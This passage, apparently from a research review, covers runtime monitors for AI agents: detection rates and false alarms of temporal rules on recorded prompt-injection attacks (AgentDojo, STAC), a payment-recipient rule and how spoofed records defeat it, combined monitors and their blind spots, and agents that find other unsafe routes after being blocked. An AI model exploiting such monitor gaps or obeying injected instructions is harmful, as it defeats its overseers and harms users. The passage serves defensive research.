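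ProbGuard's driving tests used Apollo, a driving system without a language model. ProbGuard warned of every violation in seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. But the longest warning came at a threshold of 0.7, where ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe run. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, and 0.01 seconds is too short for a car to react.

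The probabilities are also less certain than they look, because the tool learned each model from only 30 runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that keeping the error within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take between 185 and 1,016 runs for the driving models, and between 530 and about 100,000 for the household models, which must meet a stronger guarantee. Even that many runs would not help if the yes-or-no facts leave out something important about the agent's history.

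Computing the probability took about 430 milliseconds per decision in the household tests. The tool can compute the probabilities in advance and look them up, which cut the delay to under 50 milliseconds for models with up to 32 situations.

### Temporal rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested general rules on recorded runs, without running any agent. AgentDojo contains runs in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. STAC contains 483 chains of apparently harmless calls that lead to a harmful one. The team wrote five rules, each of which requires approval before one kind of risky action:

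- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- making a payment
- sending data out
- operating a device or changing its settings

They used MonPoly, an existing monitor for rules about time and data. Two other monitors, one of them with a formally verified core, flagged exactly the same STAC chains. The AgentDojo runs in the table come from GPT-4o.

| Recorded runs | Flagged |
|---|---|
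| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| harmless AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

If one run in 100 contained a successful attack and the rest were harmless, only about 2% of the alarms would be correct. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing runs for a person to review, but not for blocking actions automatically. Timing is also a problem, because the rules raised an alarm before the last harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and only at that call in another 17.7%.

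The false alarms occur mainly because the user in the AgentDojo recordings writes one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything. A rule that requires approval before a payment therefore flags every payment, just as a list of forbidden actions would. On the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs.

A rule about the recipient works better because the recordings contain the necessary data. Suppose an agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and makes a payment. In a legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the transaction history. In an attack, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an e-mail. A check on the payment alone can't tell the two apart, but this rule can:

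pay(p) → at some earlier time, p appeared in the account records

In a set of only 25 harmless banking runs, replacing the general payment rule with this one reduced false alarms from 11 (44.0%) to 6 (24.0%). It also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. Across 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. The agent would still need the user's approval for legitimate payments to new recipients.

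An attacker who can write text that looks like an account record can defeat the simple version of this rule. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by changing the rule to accept a recipient only if it came from the result of a lookup the agent made. The change stopped every attack of this kind that they tested, without affecting the detection rate or the number of false alarms. It would not help if the attacker controlled the lookup tool.

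The recordings contain no real times, so the team could not use them to test rules such as "export data only within 24 hours of consent". They propose recording 12 items for every event, including its time, the data's source and the identity of any approval. For the e-mail agent, a source entry could show that notes.txt contains salaries, but only if the program that copied them also recorded this.

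Better records are not enough if users have no opportunity to approve actions. On τ-bench, where the agent has to ask for confirmation, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded conversations contained an approval before the agent changed any data. In STAC the figure was 0.6%.

### Combining different monitors

A rule about the order of an agent's actions may need a different tool from a rule about their content. Ferrando's software, AgenticRV, lets several monitors check the same action, gives each one only the data it needs, and combines their results. In the incident-response experiment, a temporal monitor requires a recent approval and a recent backup before the agent repairs a system. A second monitor, written as ordinary code, checks the destination and text of each report. Ferrando ran seven prepared sequences that contained 34 tool calls.

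| Active monitors | Unsafe calls allowed, out of 6 | Safe calls blocked, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 0 |
| temporal monitor | 2 | 0 |
| report monitor | 2 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

The temporal monitor missed a report to a forbidden destination and a secret report that another part of the program had wrongly marked as public. The report monitor missed two repairs, one without approval and one with an approval that was too old. Ferrando designed the sequences to show this difference, so the table shows that the monitors can work together but can't be used to estimate how often they would fail in practice. Four further runs used a 3-billion-parameter language model, one run for each situation. The monitor blocked the forbidden action in all three runs that contained one.

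Combining monitors can cause errors. If a monitor counts time in events, filtering out irrelevant events can make an old approval look recent. A monitor may also treat a rejected request as a permanent violation and block everything afterwards, even though the rejected action never happened. To prevent this, AgenticRV records attempted and completed actions separately.

The software added little delay. A minimal workflow with one monitor took 1.3 milliseconds instead of 0.2. These monitors returned an answer immediately, so a real analysis would take longer.

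### Safe actions and safely completed tasks

Blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that an agent completes its tasks safely. Dantas and colleagues recommend measuring the *safe success rate*:

safe success rate = tasks completed correctly without breaking the rule / all tasks

If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks but breaks the rule in 30 of those, its safe success rate is 50%. A monitor that stops the 30 unsafe runs makes the agent safer but leaves the rate at 50%. The rate rises only if the agent finds a safe way to finish some of those 30 tasks.

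One study in their review got a much worse result on τ-bench. Its monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to continue. Dantas and colleagues call this loss in task success the *verifier tax*.

On the same benchmark, by contrast, the share of tasks completed within the policy rose with Agent-C. Agent-C checks every call against all the rules, so it also rejects alternative routes that break a rule, and the model must then propose something else. This may explain part of the difference, but the studies may also have used different models and rules. Dantas and colleagues note that the evidence for the verifier tax comes from a single study and needs independent replication. They give seven of the nine main claims in their review the lowest grade for certainty.

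The rules themselves may be the weakest part. On one benchmark in the review, only 24.8% to 34.2% of a language model's translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Kamath and colleagues report that leading models can translate policies into Agent-C's rules, but a person still has to check the result. If a translated rule requires approval for deleting files but not for overwriting them, the agent can still destroy data even when the monitor enforces the rule correctly.
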